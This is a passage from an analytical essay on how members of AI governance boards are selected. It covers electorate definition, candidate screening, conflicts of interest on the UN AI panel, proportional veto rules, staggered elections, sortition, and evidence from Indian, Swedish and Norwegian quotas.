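Most research on committee elections assumes a list of voters, a wide choice of candidates, one count that fills every seat, and voters who benefit when someone they support is elected. Parliamentary elections roughly meet these conditions, but AI boards meet none of them. Although the theorems remain true, a rule that protects a small group in a parliament may protect it much less on an AI board.

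### Who is the electorate?

Justified representation protects groups of at least *n*/*k* voters, so applying it requires knowing *n*, the number of voters. In a national parliamentary election, *n* comes from the electoral roll. AI systems affect people in many countries, including people who have never knowingly used one, and no register lists them all. Until someone decides who can vote, *n*/*k* cannot be calculated, and no group can show that a board has broken the guarantee.

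The choice of electorate can matter more than the voting rule. Suppose 20 million AI users speak a minority language. If the electorate is the 100 million AI users in their country, they make up 20% of it, and a proportional rule guarantees them a seat on a board of five. If the electorate is instead a billion users worldwide, they make up 2%, and the board would need 50 seats to guarantee them one.

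| Electorate | Source of the list | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| States | UN membership | Stateless peoples, and minorities whose governments ignore them |
| Company staff | Payroll | Contractors, customers and everyone else the products affect |
| Users | Accounts | People affected by systems that others use |
| Members of a professional society | Membership records | People outside the profession |
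| Civil-society groups | A register, if someone keeps one | People whom no organisation represents |

States are the easiest voters to list. If the UN's 193 member states elected its 40-seat scientific panel by a proportional rule, any five states that agreed on a candidate could secure a seat, because 193/41 is about 4.7. The five least populous members together have little more than 100,000 inhabitants. Kurds number in the tens of millions but have no state, so they would depend on the governments of countries where they are a minority.

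A payroll is also an accurate list, but the people on it depend on the company for their income. User accounts cover far more people, though one person may have several and a family may share one. They also miss many of the people with the most to lose, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software who never had an account with the company that made it. Professional societies have reliable membership records and long experience of elections, and their members can judge a candidate's research. But few of them are likely to have had an algorithm stop their benefits.

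Civil-society groups can speak for some of the people missing from these lists, but anyone can found one. If 100 groups elect a board of nine, a bloc needs more than ten votes to be sure of a seat. If a company then sets up 12 new groups, the threshold rises only to 11.2, so their 12 votes secure a seat. Someone therefore has to check who funds and controls each group, and whoever does this has a lot of power over the result.

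A partial fix is to give several electorates their own seats. Suppose staff, users and civil-society groups each have 100 delegates and elect three members of a nine-seat board. If 28 civil-society delegates from disability organisations vote as a bloc, they exceed that electorate's threshold of 25 and win a seat. In a single election with all 300 delegates, they would fall short of the 30 votes needed. But if the 28 were spread evenly across the three electorates, they would win no seat either way. This design helps groups concentrated in one electorate, and someone still has to decide how many seats each electorate should get.

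Quotas on candidates don't have this problem, since a minimum of two members from developing countries means the same thing whoever votes. This may be one reason AI bodies use them instead of representation constraints, which need a list of voters for every protected group.

### Who gets onto the list of candidates?

The guarantees apply only to people who are standing. In a parliamentary election, a group without a candidate can usually put one forward. But expert panels first remove applicants who don't meet their requirements, then consider the balance of the rest. The United Nations says it assessed all the candidates for outstanding expertise, then identified 40 members by weighing that expertise together with discipline, geography, gender and level of development. It has published the total number of applications, but its account doesn't include the number of applicants who passed the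 first assessment.

Screening can make a reasonable floor impossible to meet. Suppose a five-seat board must have at least two members from low-income countries, and every member must have a PhD and no job at an AI company. If eight people from those countries apply but fewer than two meet both requirements, the board cannot meet the floor.

| Applicants from low-income countries | PhD | No PhD | Total |
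|---|---|---|---|
| No job at an AI company | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Job at an AI company | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Four of the eight candidates meet the PhD requirement and five meet the independence requirement, but only one meets both, so no feasible committee exists. Checking each requirement separately would not have revealed the problem. This could plausibly happen in a country with few research universities, where companies may employ most of the people with doctorates in AI.

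The board could lower the floor to one, but that would treat the applicants as the cause of a shortage that its own requirements created. It could accept equivalent experience in place of a PhD, as the EU's scientific panel does. If two of the four applicants without a PhD qualified that way, the pool would grow to three. Letting company employees serve, but keeping them out of discussions about their employers, would bring it to four. The board could also set different requirements for different seats. Someone who has spent ten years helping people appeal against automated benefit decisions may know more than a professor about how those systems fail, but probably couldn't assess a technical evaluation of a new model.

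A shortlist can also make a quota impossible to meet, even without any formal requirement. Suppose assessors score 100 applicants and pass on the best 20, and the three from a particular community come 15th, 24th and 31st. The board then cannot meet a floor of two members from that community, although applying the floor to the full list would have seated the 15th and 24th. Organisers can avoid this by applying the quotas to everyone who is good enough to serve. They could also publish how many people from each group remain after each stage, so outsiders can see whether a community had no qualified applicants or a particular requirement excluded them.

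### Whom do the members answer to?

In these models, a voter is represented if the committee includes someone that voter approves. That is a fair simplification for a parliament, where members who ignore their supporters risk losing the next election. It works less well for experts who serve in a personal capacity, as all 40 members of the UN panel do. The UN General Assembly's resolution contains no procedure for a state or community to recall a member.

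For a panel that judges evidence, this independence is deliberate. An expert who changed a finding to please the government that nominated them would be doing the job badly. A marginalised group can hope that such a member will notice evidence about its situation, but not that they will follow its instructions. On a board that has to choose between conflicting interests, however, a group has good reason to want a member it can replace.

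Members who don't answer to a constituency may still answer to an employer. The United Nations' list of panel members includes people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank, and another co-founded Multiverse Computing, a quantum and AI company. The limit of two members per affiliation still allows people from many different companies to serve.

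*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published while states were still negotiating, recommended that a council of 40 states approve, as a slate, a committee of experts with no direct links to industry or government. The Assembly instead required candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations, and it has no rule on when members must withdraw from a discussion (recusal).

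#### Independence can conflict with representation

A ban on company employees would have reduced the panel's links to industry, but it would also have excluded the Ethiopian member, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. She or he is one of only four members from African countries without a university post in Europe or North America. A broader ban on people who run or have founded companies could also exclude the members from Cabo Verde and South Africa, leaving only the Ugandan member of those four. The rule would be the same for everyone, but regions where fewer experts can make a career entirely in universities would lose more of their candidates.

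Recusal is a milder remedy, but it can undo a quota for part of the board's work. Suppose a nine-seat board must have at least three members from developing countries, and it has exactly three, two of whom work for the same company. Whenever the board discusses that company, those two withdraw, leaving one member from a developing country among the remaining seven. A board could prevent this by requiring the floor to hold even after any one company's employees withdraw. In the model, this means adding another floor for each company, on the number of members from developing countries who don't work there.

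#### The dispute over the UN panel

Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that states left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. So the panel's experts must design the safeguards that apply to them.

When the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised it for leaving out individual members' interests. The report named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They compared it with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes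 individual experts' declarations in a searchable database, and with the UN's climate panel, where a standing committee reviews confidential ones. They wanted the AI panel to publish full declarations and to have a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. (Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after the reporting. Such ties are harder to catch with a quota than employment is, because a member may work for a university or charity and still depend on money from someone with a stake in an AI company.

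Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, describes the UN's safeguards more favourably. By this account, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on measures to deal with conflicts of interest, including recusal. If so, the UN went further than the resolution required. But unless it publishes those agreements, the public can't tell which members should be absent from which discussions and has to trust the people who made the agreements.

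Kahl's main concern is that institutions check conflicts one appointment at a time. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. He is also on an advisory board for a British government research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. The British government says the board has no role in choosing which projects get funding, and Kahl presents the case as a question for the institutions, not an allegation against Bengio. Overlapping appointments also matter for quotas, because each body applies its quotas separately. If several bodies choose the same well-known people, each can look balanced even though together they hear from fewer people than they have seats.

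The European Union (2025) set a stricter formal rule that experts on its scientific panel should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubted that this would be enough. The council's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that the European Commission couldn't "actively manage" conflicts of interest because companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic research. It also warns that companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel weren't objectively impartial. However, a complete ban on industry funding would shrink the pool of candidates, and low-income applicants like those in the example above might be the first to drop out.

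### Can a group rely on its own member?

Proportional rules suit situations in which people can use the parts of the result they like and ignore the rest. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) gives the example of a buffet, where a guest who finds a dish they enjoy doesn't mind that other dishes are unpleasant. But if a university department adopts ten rules for supervising PhD students, a lecturer who likes two of them must still follow the other eight and may object strongly to them.

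An AI board's decisions affect people whether or not they have a sympathetic member on the board. If a regulator's board approves a system for detecting benefit fraud, for example, all claimants have to live with the result. A small group may therefore care more about keeping people it considers dangerous off the board than about having one ally on it. Justified representation doesn't address this, because a board could satisfy it with one member the group approves of and eight it fears.

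#### How proportional vetoes work

Aziz and colleagues give groups a share of the power to exclude candidates, based on an idea the economist Hervé Moulin developed for single-winner elections. With *m* candidates and *n* voters, each voter has slightly less than *m*/*n* vetoes, and members of a group can pool their vetoes. A winner fails Moulin's test if some group could eliminate everyone except candidates whom all its members prefer to that winner.

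The new version applies to committees. A group can demand that at least ℓ candidates from some set stay off the committee if the group's vetoes could ensure that candidates all its members prefer take their places. Aziz and colleagues call the set of committees that meet every such demand the proportional multiwinner veto core.

In one of their examples, five candidates compete for two seats, and a majority ranks *y*₁ and *y*₂ above *x*₁ and *x*₂. The fifth candidate, *z*, may be ranked anywhere. If the majority has 51 of 100 voters, it has just under 51 × 5/100 = 2.55 vetoes, enough to eliminate two candidates. If it removes *z* and *x*₁, only *y*₁, *y*₂ and *x*₂ are left for the two seats. At least one *y* must then win a seat, so the committee {*x*₁, *x*₂} fails the test.

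A suitable committee always exists, and organisers can find one by turning the election around:

1. Reverse every ballot, so that each voter's least favourite candidate comes first.
2. Use the single transferable vote to fill *m* − *k* places on a list of people who will not serve.
3. Seat the *k* candidates who are left.

The ordinary proportionality guarantee for ranked ballots then applies to the list of losers. Suppose 100 voters rank 30 candidates for nine seats, so 21 must lose. If any five voters rank the same candidate last, that candidate must lose, because five is more than 100/21. A bloc of 12 that agrees on the two worst candidates can keep both out. Under a proportional rule, the same bloc would have only just enough votes to win one seat.

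#### Why a minority might not want this

The majority can also veto candidates. Suppose the 12 all rank *e* first and the other 88 all rank *e* last. The usual guarantee for ranked ballots requires the board to include *e*, since 12 is more than 100/9. The veto guarantee requires the board to exclude *e*, since five opponents would be enough, so no board can meet both guarantees.

This is a serious problem for marginalised groups, because the candidates who represent them most distinctively may also be the ones the majority most dislikes. Vetoes would help such a group block a hostile candidate, but they would give everyone else an even stronger right to block the group's own candidates. The guarantee seems safest for a group that fears a particular opponent and has no controversial candidate of its own.

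The number of candidates also matters. When only 12 candidates run for nine seats, three lose, and the 12 voters are too few to exclude anyone. If an appointing body offers a slate with exactly as many names as seats, the only way to exclude anyone is to reject the whole slate.

Approval ballots don't provide enough information for this, because they don't distinguish dislike from indifference. Aziz and colleagues use full rankings. They also mention research on ballots where voters mark each candidate as for, against or neutral, which would be easier to fill in than a ranking of 30 names. Checking that a committee respects every possible group's vetoes is computationally hard, but checking this for one given group of voters is fast. A community with a complaint could therefore have its own case checked, even on a large board.

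Those appointing a board could use this idea by publishing a longlist and letting each affected community strike out a limited number of names. The theorem wouldn't cover this procedure, but it suggests giving each community strikes in proportion to its size and listing many more names than there are seats.

Vetoes might also apply to what the board publishes. Aziz and colleagues suggest that in a joint statement it may matter more to leave out claims that some people strongly oppose than to include everyone's favourites. Tucker and colleagues argue nearly the opposite about the UN panel, whose preliminary report presented a broad consensus and noted that no member endorsed every point. They argued that the report should have set out the competing views. For a scientific panel, their approach seems better for small groups, because the majority might strike out a minority's warning.

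### What if the seats come up a few at a time?

The models usually fill all the seats in a single election, but many real boards replace some of their members each year. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2024) uses the Executive Council of AAAI, an international association of AI researchers, as its main example. AAAI's members elect a third of the council each year and want it to cover the major subfields and regions and to be diverse in gender and seniority. A voter who supports none of this year's winners may still be content if someone elected last year represents them well.

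Standard rules ignore members still serving from earlier elections, which can leave a small group without a seat. For example, the blocs of 64, 24 and 12 voters described earlier might elect a council of nine, filling three seats each year for three-year terms. Proportional approval voting can treat each election separately, or it can include the sitting members when calculating which new members would add most to the score.

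| Election | Seats for the three blocs if counted separately | Seats if the count includes sitting members |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Year 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Year 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Full council | 6, 3, 0 | 6, 2, 1 |

The bloc of 12 never wins a seat if each election is counted separately, because the threshold is 25 votes every year. If the count includes sitting members, the bloc wins a seat in the third year. It keeps that seat if nobody's votes change, because the seat comes up again every third year and the bloc's claim to it is as strong as before. The organisers only have to keep sitting members' names on the ballot, so that voters can mark the ones they already approve of.

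The year 2 result would look strange by itself, because the largest bloc wins every seat filled that year with 64% of the votes. The organisers would have to explain that voters are completing a council rather than electing a new one. The method also depends on the blocs lasting. If the 12 lose three members before the third election, they have only nine votes. The largest bloc's claim to a seventh seat, 9.1, then beats theirs, even though they have waited two years.

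Elkind and colleagues raise the possibility of guaranteeing a seat every few rounds to a group too small for a permanent one. Suppose a bloc has 5% of the votes, and three successive councils of nine members each serve three years. If all 27 seats are treated as one election, the threshold for a seat is 1/28 of the votes, or about 3.6%. The bloc would earn one seat and have a member for three of the nine years.

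Whether that is fair depends on how one measures fairness. The group gets roughly its share over the whole nine years, but has no representative for most of that time. Elkind and colleagues therefore also consider rules that evaluate each period separately and rules that limit how long a voter can go without a satisfactory result. Limiting the wait seems important for AI boards, because a board might settle the rules for a technology before the group's turn comes.

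Rotation also requires a board that will last. All 40 terms on the UN panel run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. If every panel had 40 members and no state had a second national chosen until every state had had one, it would take five panels, or 15 years, to include all 193 states. But the General Assembly has said only that it may consider the panel's future during a review in 2027, so nobody can yet promise a state or community a place on the next panel.

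Filling every seat together keeps the seat threshold low and lets the organisers balance the whole panel at once, but all the experienced members may leave on the same day. A panel could keep most of both benefits by renewing half its seats at a time and applying its quotas to the full membership, including those who stay.

### Could a lottery replace the electorate?

If nobody can agree on who should vote, a board could choose its members by lot, a method called sortition. A group then doesn't need to agree on a candidate or win anyone else's support, because its expected share of the seats equals its share of the people in the draw. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) treats the French Citizens' Convention on Climate as a model for AI. The convention's organisers used a lottery to choose 150 people who reflected the population's gender, age, education, social and economic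 background, type of area and province.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually send out thousands of invitations, then choose a panel from the volunteers to meet quotas on several attributes. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that typically only 2% to 5% of the people invited agree to take part, and that the volunteers don't resemble the population. For Climate Assembly UK, people with the highest level of qualifications made up 63% of the volunteers but 27% of the public.

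Quotas correct the panel's makeup but give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Climate Assembly UK had 110 places and about 1,700 volunteers. Limiting the most highly qualified volunteers to 27% of the places gives them about 30, so their average chance is less than 3%, compared with about 13% for everyone else. Some inequality is unavoidable, but older selection methods added more than the quotas required because they did not account for individual chances.

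#### Making the chances as equal as possible

Flanigan and colleagues' leximin algorithm chooses a lottery over whole panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Integer programming finds the possible panels, and a second calculation sets each panel's probability.

Suppose the seven candidates A to G from the earlier election are now volunteers for a panel of four, which must include at least two women and at least two southerners. Thirteen possible panels meet both minimums. One simple method would be to pick one of the 13 at random.

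| Volunteers | Random choice among the 13 panels | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, northern men | 31% | 50% |
| C and D, northern women | 62% | 50% |
| E and F, southern men | 62% | 50% |
| G, southern woman | 92% | 100% |

A northern man can serve only if G does too, since she counts towards both floors, and there is never room for both A and B. The two therefore cannot both have more than a 50% chance of serving. Leximin gives each of them 50% by drawing from the eight panels with one person from each combination of sex and region.

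When voters chose the committee, G needed a floor for southern women to get in with her 25 approvals. In the lottery, the two ordinary floors guarantee her a place. People with rare combinations of attributes can do well under a lottery with quotas, if they volunteer. However, if G were ill, CDEF would be the only panel that met the floors, and A and B would have no chance of a place.

Flanigan and colleagues tested leximin on data from ten real assemblies. In a pool of about 1,700 volunteers for 110 places, the previous method gave some people a chance of selection below 0.1%, while leximin gave everyone at least about 2.6%. By the time the paper appeared, organisers had used the algorithm to select the members of more than 40 assemblies.

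People may not trust a lottery run inside a computer. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) shows how to turn the lottery into a numbered list of, say, 1,000 panels, with little change to anyone's chance of being selected. An official can then draw the winning number in public. For the A–G panel, eight numbered balls would be enough.

Another weakness is that volunteers can lie about themselves. Claiming a rare combination of attributes can greatly improve someone's chances, as G's certainty of a place shows. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, found that leximin is vulnerable to such lies and that other ways of equalising the chances reward them less, especially in large pools. To deal with dropouts, the method in *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) chooses reserves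 according to which members are likely to leave and how hard they would be to replace without breaking the quotas.

#### Does this solve the problem of the missing electorate?

A lottery removes the need for voters, but someone still has to decide who receives an invitation. A national assembly can use a list of addresses. No such list exists for the world, so the organisers of the Global Assembly, a 2021 citizens' assembly on climate, drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and asked local organisations to recruit people near each one.

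A global draw by population would rarely give very small groups a seat. A people of five million would have about a 6% chance of a seat on a panel of 100. To be sure of one, it would need its own quota, and the organisers would have to justify giving it a quota while denying one to thousands of other groups of similar size. The lottery also does not adjust for how strongly AI affects people. Sending more invitations to people a system has harmed would help, but somebody would first have to identify them.

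#### Choosing AI ethics boards by lot

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, wants AI governance to be based on selection by lot, though it has no active project on AI. It argues that what AI should do is a political question that company owners, experts and politicians shouldn't settle alone. A company or regulator could apply this argument by choosing its AI ethics board by lot from a pool of volunteers, with quotas for the communities its systems affect most.

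One objection to choosing board members at random is that they won't understand the technology. Ter-Minassian sets out a version from *Le goût du vrai*, in which the French physicist Étienne Klein argues that scientific truth comes from testing, not agreement, and that science has to give expert knowledge more weight than other opinions. This is a good argument against asking a random panel whether a safety test is valid. It is a weaker argument against asking the panel whether a city should use face recognition at all, since experts on face recognition have no special authority over how much privacy people should give up for security.

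The French convention suggests that ordinary people can handle technical subjects with enough support. Over seven sessions, its members learned about climate policy from specialists, worked in five groups and produced 149 proposals. Ter-Minassian also reports that some of them thought the experts were steering the discussion, and that activists lobbied them near the venue. President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without a filter", but the government didn't carry out most of them in their original form. A company could likewise change or ignore an ethics board's proposals, whoever sat on it.

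Time is also a difficulty, because the convention took several months and a company may want to release a new model within weeks. DemocracyNext thinks slowing decisions a little could be an advantage. A standing board would be faster than a new assembly for each question because its members would need to learn the basics only once, but the longer term would put off more volunteers.

Volunteer bias is harder to remove. Suppose organisers send 10,000 invitations and 3% of people accept. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about three of the 300 volunteers if its members accepted as often as everyone else, and one or two if they accepted half as often. A quota of at least two members might then be impossible to meet. Even when it can be met, quotas correct only for the attributes organisers record. A panel can have the right number of disabled members and still lack anyone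 too ill to travel or who distrusts official letters. The French organisers paid participants and compensated them for lost earnings, which removes one reason to refuse but not the others.

A board that needs specialists could hold the lottery after the expertise screen. The UN could have identified all the well-qualified people among its roughly 2,600 applicants, then drawn 40 at random under quotas for nationality, region and gender. This would have protected the Secretary-General from the accusation of picking agreeable people, and the quotas would have been public. But a board drawn this way can include only the kinds of people who pass the screen, and nobody can choose the best of them or check that the 40 members cover the subject between them.

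## Does a reserved seat change what a body decides?

A group usually wants a seat to influence the board's decisions, but whether the seat comes by quota, vote or lottery, the group's member might lose every vote, hardly get to speak or agree with everyone else. There is almost no evidence on this from AI boards yet. The UN panel has sat only since February 2026, and no study seems to have tested whether a quota changed an AI board's decisions. But researchers have studied the question for decades in village councils, political parties and company boards, and some of those studies are close to experiments.

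### Women at the head of village councils

In the early 1990s, India amended its constitution to reserve a third of village council seats, and a third of council head posts, for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after wells, roads and other public works. To choose which councils had to have a woman as head, officials went down numbered lists and took every third council, so the choice was effectively random.

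Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, compared 265 councils with and without a reserved head, in one district of West Bengal and one of Rajasthan. They measured what women and men wanted by counting the formal requests each group had brought to the council. The table shows each topic's share of the requests about public works, and what they found in the villages about two years into the heads' terms.

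| Public works | Women's requests | Men's requests | Villages with a reserved head | Other villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 new or repaired facilities | 14.7 |
| West Bengal, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% had good roads | 23% |
| Rajasthan, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 new or repaired facilities | 4.7 |
| Rajasthan, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% had good roads | 98% |

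The most telling results are for roads, which were better under women heads in West Bengal, where women asked for them more often than men did, and worse in Rajasthan, where women asked for them less often. This makes it hard to argue that women heads just spent more on everything. Irrigation in West Bengal didn't fit the pattern. Men asked for it five times as often as women, but women heads built about as much of it as men heads did.

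The women were poorer and less experienced than other heads, which could have affected their decisions. But the differences in spending remained when Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared the women with men who were also new to the post, or who also held posts reserved for disadvantaged castes. Women heads were no more responsive than men to complaints from a particular village. They seem to have spent more on water because they had the same priorities as other women. This is encouraging for expert panels, whose members don't take instructions from a constituency.

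However, the study is about the head of the council, its only full-time member. When West Bengal reserved only ordinary seats in 1993, women's share of councillors rose to 36%, but just 196 of 3,324 councils chose a woman as head, and the change was widely seen as a disappointment. The closest equivalent on the UN panel is therefore the co-chair's post reserved for someone from a developing country, rather than one of the 40 seats. That comparison is still loose, because a council head helps to spend a budget, while a co-chair helps to write a report.

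### Weaker results for castes

In some years, the same councils also reserve the head's post for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. In *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, Dunning and Nilekani (2013) studied whether this brought members of those groups more jobs and welfare benefits. Officials rotate the reservation, starting with the councils where the group is largest, so councils near the cut-off in any year have a nearly equal chance of getting a quota. The researchers compared 512 councils near the cut-off in three states.

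The quota made little measurable difference. Kopas's *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?* reports that people from the targeted groups were 1.6 percentage points more likely to report a job or benefit from a council with a quota, with a margin of error of about seven points. Spending on four welfare programmes didn't differ significantly either. But the researchers' *Online Appendix* (2012) shows that they were 10 to 13 points more likely to say that their groups got priority for council funds. The quota seems to have affected people's beliefs about the council more than the benefits they received from it.

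Dunning and Nilekani attribute this to party loyalty, which cuts across caste. Members of the council president's party were up to 30% more likely to receive a job or benefit. In a separate experiment, villagers heard a speech by a fictitious candidate whose party and caste the researchers varied at random. A shared party increased villagers' willingness to vote for the candidate more than a shared caste did.

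One possible reason these results look so different from Chattopadhyay and Duflo's is that a new well serves everyone nearby, while a job goes to one household and is an obvious reward for a party supporter. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Dunning and Nilekani also found that quotas for women heads raised the share of women with a job from the national employment scheme from 16% to 24%. The corresponding estimate for caste quotas was a rise of 3.4 points. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the gap between them could be due to chance.

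In their data from Udaipur, the Rajasthan district that Chattopadhyay and Duflo had studied, 12% of women under a reserved head said the council's spending priority matched their own, compared with 27% elsewhere. The sample was small and the difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if reservation made councils follow women's priorities more closely.

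If the difference is real, the most plausible explanation is electoral. Women are about half of every electorate, whereas a Scheduled Caste candidate usually needs votes from other castes and the backing of a party they don't control. A quota on candidates therefore lets outsiders choose among the group's members. Tóth (2022) summarises a similar argument, that such quotas are unlikely to have much effect while parties dominate the financing and promotion of candidates. An institution that appoints a whole AI panel has even more control than a party, so the caste results may be the better guide for appointed boards.

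### Giving the seat something to work with

Results from other levels of Indian government suggest that a quota does more when its members hold real powers. In areas that India designates for Scheduled Tribes, the law permanently reserves at least half the council seats and all the leadership posts for them, instead of rotating the reservations. Using data on nearly 250,000 villages, *Representation and Development Across Groups* found significant gains for these tribes from the national employment scheme, mostly at the expense of better-off groups.

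In state assemblies, by contrast, a member has only one vote among many. In *From quotas to classrooms*, Owens, Upward and Vinod compared constituencies just above and below the cut-off for reserving a seat for Scheduled Castes. Reserved constituencies developed no faster than others, even after members got local funds to spend. But in 2010 a national law required private schools to give a quarter of their primary places free to children from poor families and minority groups, and states varied widely in applying it. Private school enrolment then rose by 1.6 percentage points more in reserved constituencies than in others, and by 0.8 points more among Scheduled Caste children.

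Owens and colleagues caution that the members elected to these seats were also younger and more often women, so caste may not be the only cause. Even so, the timing suggests that representatives achieved more once a law gave them something specific to press for. For an AI board, the equivalent might be a rule requiring a company to test its systems in minority languages. A member from one of those communities could then ask why the company hadn't done the tests, instead of persuading the whole board that they were needed.

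### Do quotas lower the quality of members?

A common objection to quotas is that they replace able people with less able ones. Sweden's Social Democrats provided a good test in 1993, when the party made its local branches alternate men and women on their candidate lists. *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke and colleagues, 2017) compares places where the rule greatly increased the share of women with places where the share changed little. It measures politicians' competence by whether they earned more than people of similar age, education, occupation and location.

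Where women's share of the party's seats rose by ten points more, the share of competent men rose by an extra 2.5 to 4.4 points, depending on the method. Women's competence didn't change significantly. Besley and colleagues think that mediocre party leaders had protected themselves by choosing mediocre colleagues, and that the quota disrupted this. In the first election under the rule, a ten-point larger increase in women's share made mediocre leaders 11 points less likely to stay on the list, relative to competent ones.

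By 2014, the effect on competence had disappeared. Earnings are also a doubtful measure of competence for marginalised groups, since discrimination can hold down the pay of very capable people. But for men, the measure agreed well with test scores from military service, and results based on those scores were similar.

The Swedish explanation fits only AI boards whose insiders choose their own colleagues and might feel threatened by strong ones. Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees, although nothing suggests that they avoid strong candidates. The UN's Secretary-General would not lose the job by recommending an outstanding scientist, so the explanation fits less well there.

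The Swedish parties' experience is also relevant to how strictly a rule should be worded. The Social Democrats recommended 40% women in 1988 and 50% in 1991 with little effect, and similar recommendations by two other parties did no better. Only the compulsory rule clearly raised the share of women, by about ten percentage points in one election. The European Commission's duty to seek gender balance "to the extent possible" looks more like the recommendations than the compulsory rule.

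Anderson and Francois (2017) also argue that reserving posts can improve government for the whole village when village politics follows lines of identity.

### The dispute over Norway's company boards

Norway required public companies to fill about 40% of their board seats with women by 2008 or face dissolution. In *The Changing of the Boards* (2012), Ahern and Dittmar found that the quota cost shareholders money. When a minister announced the plan in 2002, shares in companies with no women directors fell by about 3.5%, while shares in companies with at least one barely fell. Companies that had to change their boards most also lost value in later years, which Ahern and Dittmar linked to younger and less experienced directors.

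Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn tested the same claim in *Does Gender-Balancing the Board Reduce Firm Value?* and could not reject the possibility that the law had no effect on value. Women's share of directors rose from 5% in 2001 to 40% in 2008, but companies did not enlarge their boards to make room, and there was no significant evidence that they changed legal form to escape the law. The pattern of appointments also did not suggest a shortage of qualified women.

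A later version of the paper, *Valuation effects of Norway's board gender-quota law revisited*, makes three criticisms of the original study. News about the quota came out gradually, so it is hard to identify the day investors learned of it. Share prices in one country tend to move together, so a fall in many of them on the same day is weaker evidence than it would be if they moved independently. The deadline also fell close to the financial crisis, which affected some kinds of company more than others.

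The critics have the better argument. The evidence no longer supports a confident claim that the quota was expensive, though a modest loss could have gone undetected among the ordinary movements of share prices.

We can't tell from share prices whether the new directors made different decisions. In *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (2013), Matsa and Miller found that companies subject to the quota laid off fewer workers than similar companies elsewhere, which raised their labour costs and reduced short-term profits. This suggests that the change in membership affected decisions. Shareholders and employees may therefore judge the quota differently.

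Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019) found in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* that the women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than their female predecessors, and that the pay gap between men and women on boards narrowed. But they found no sign that other women in the companies gained, including those with similar qualifications to the new directors. Putting more women on an AI company's board might likewise do little for women elsewhere in the company, or for women who use its products.

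### Who speaks, and how many members does a group need?

A member who rarely speaks can't change many minds. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker put 470 people into 94 groups of five, each with between zero and five women. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members would earn in a later task. The researchers randomly assigned groups to decide by majority or unanimously.

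Women spoke much less than men when they were a small minority in a group that decided by majority vote. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously, and when women were the majority under majority rule. Requiring everyone's agreement gives the others a reason to listen to a lone member. Once women outnumber men, majority rule serves them better because unanimity then protects the men.

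This suggests that a board with one or two members from a marginalised group should look for consensus, and that a board with many of them can safely vote. But the participants were strangers who met once. Experts on a standing panel know each other's reputations, write as well as talk, and may divide the work so that nobody hears from all 60 members on anything. The result is a reason to watch who speaks on these panels, but it doesn't predict what will happen on them.

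The experiment also bears on the older idea of critical mass, that a minority has little influence until it reaches a certain size. The idea goes back to Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), which described how women became "tokens" when they made up less than about 15% of a group. Colleagues watched them closely and treated them as examples of all women. Campaigners later settled on a threshold of about 30%, and some writers on company boards prefer a minimum of three women.

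Drude Dahlerup, an early critic who studied women in Nordic politics, found no clear turning point. She suggested looking for "critical acts" that improve a minority's position, such as recruiting other women. Sarah Childs and Mona Lena Krook have since argued for studying "critical actors", the individuals who start a change, regardless of how many others share their background.

The evidence favours the critics. Indian councils changed their spending when one woman held the right post, and in the experiment the number of women needed to make a difference depended on the decision rule. A second or third member can still help, if only by sharing the work. A floor of 30% would mean two members on a board of five, three on a board of nine and 18 on a panel of 60, and there's no reason to expect those numbers to have the same effect.

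### What one, three or 20 members of the EU panel can do

The EU's scientific panel is unusual in having written thresholds for what a minority of its members can do. The European Commission's regulation sets them for three of its powers:

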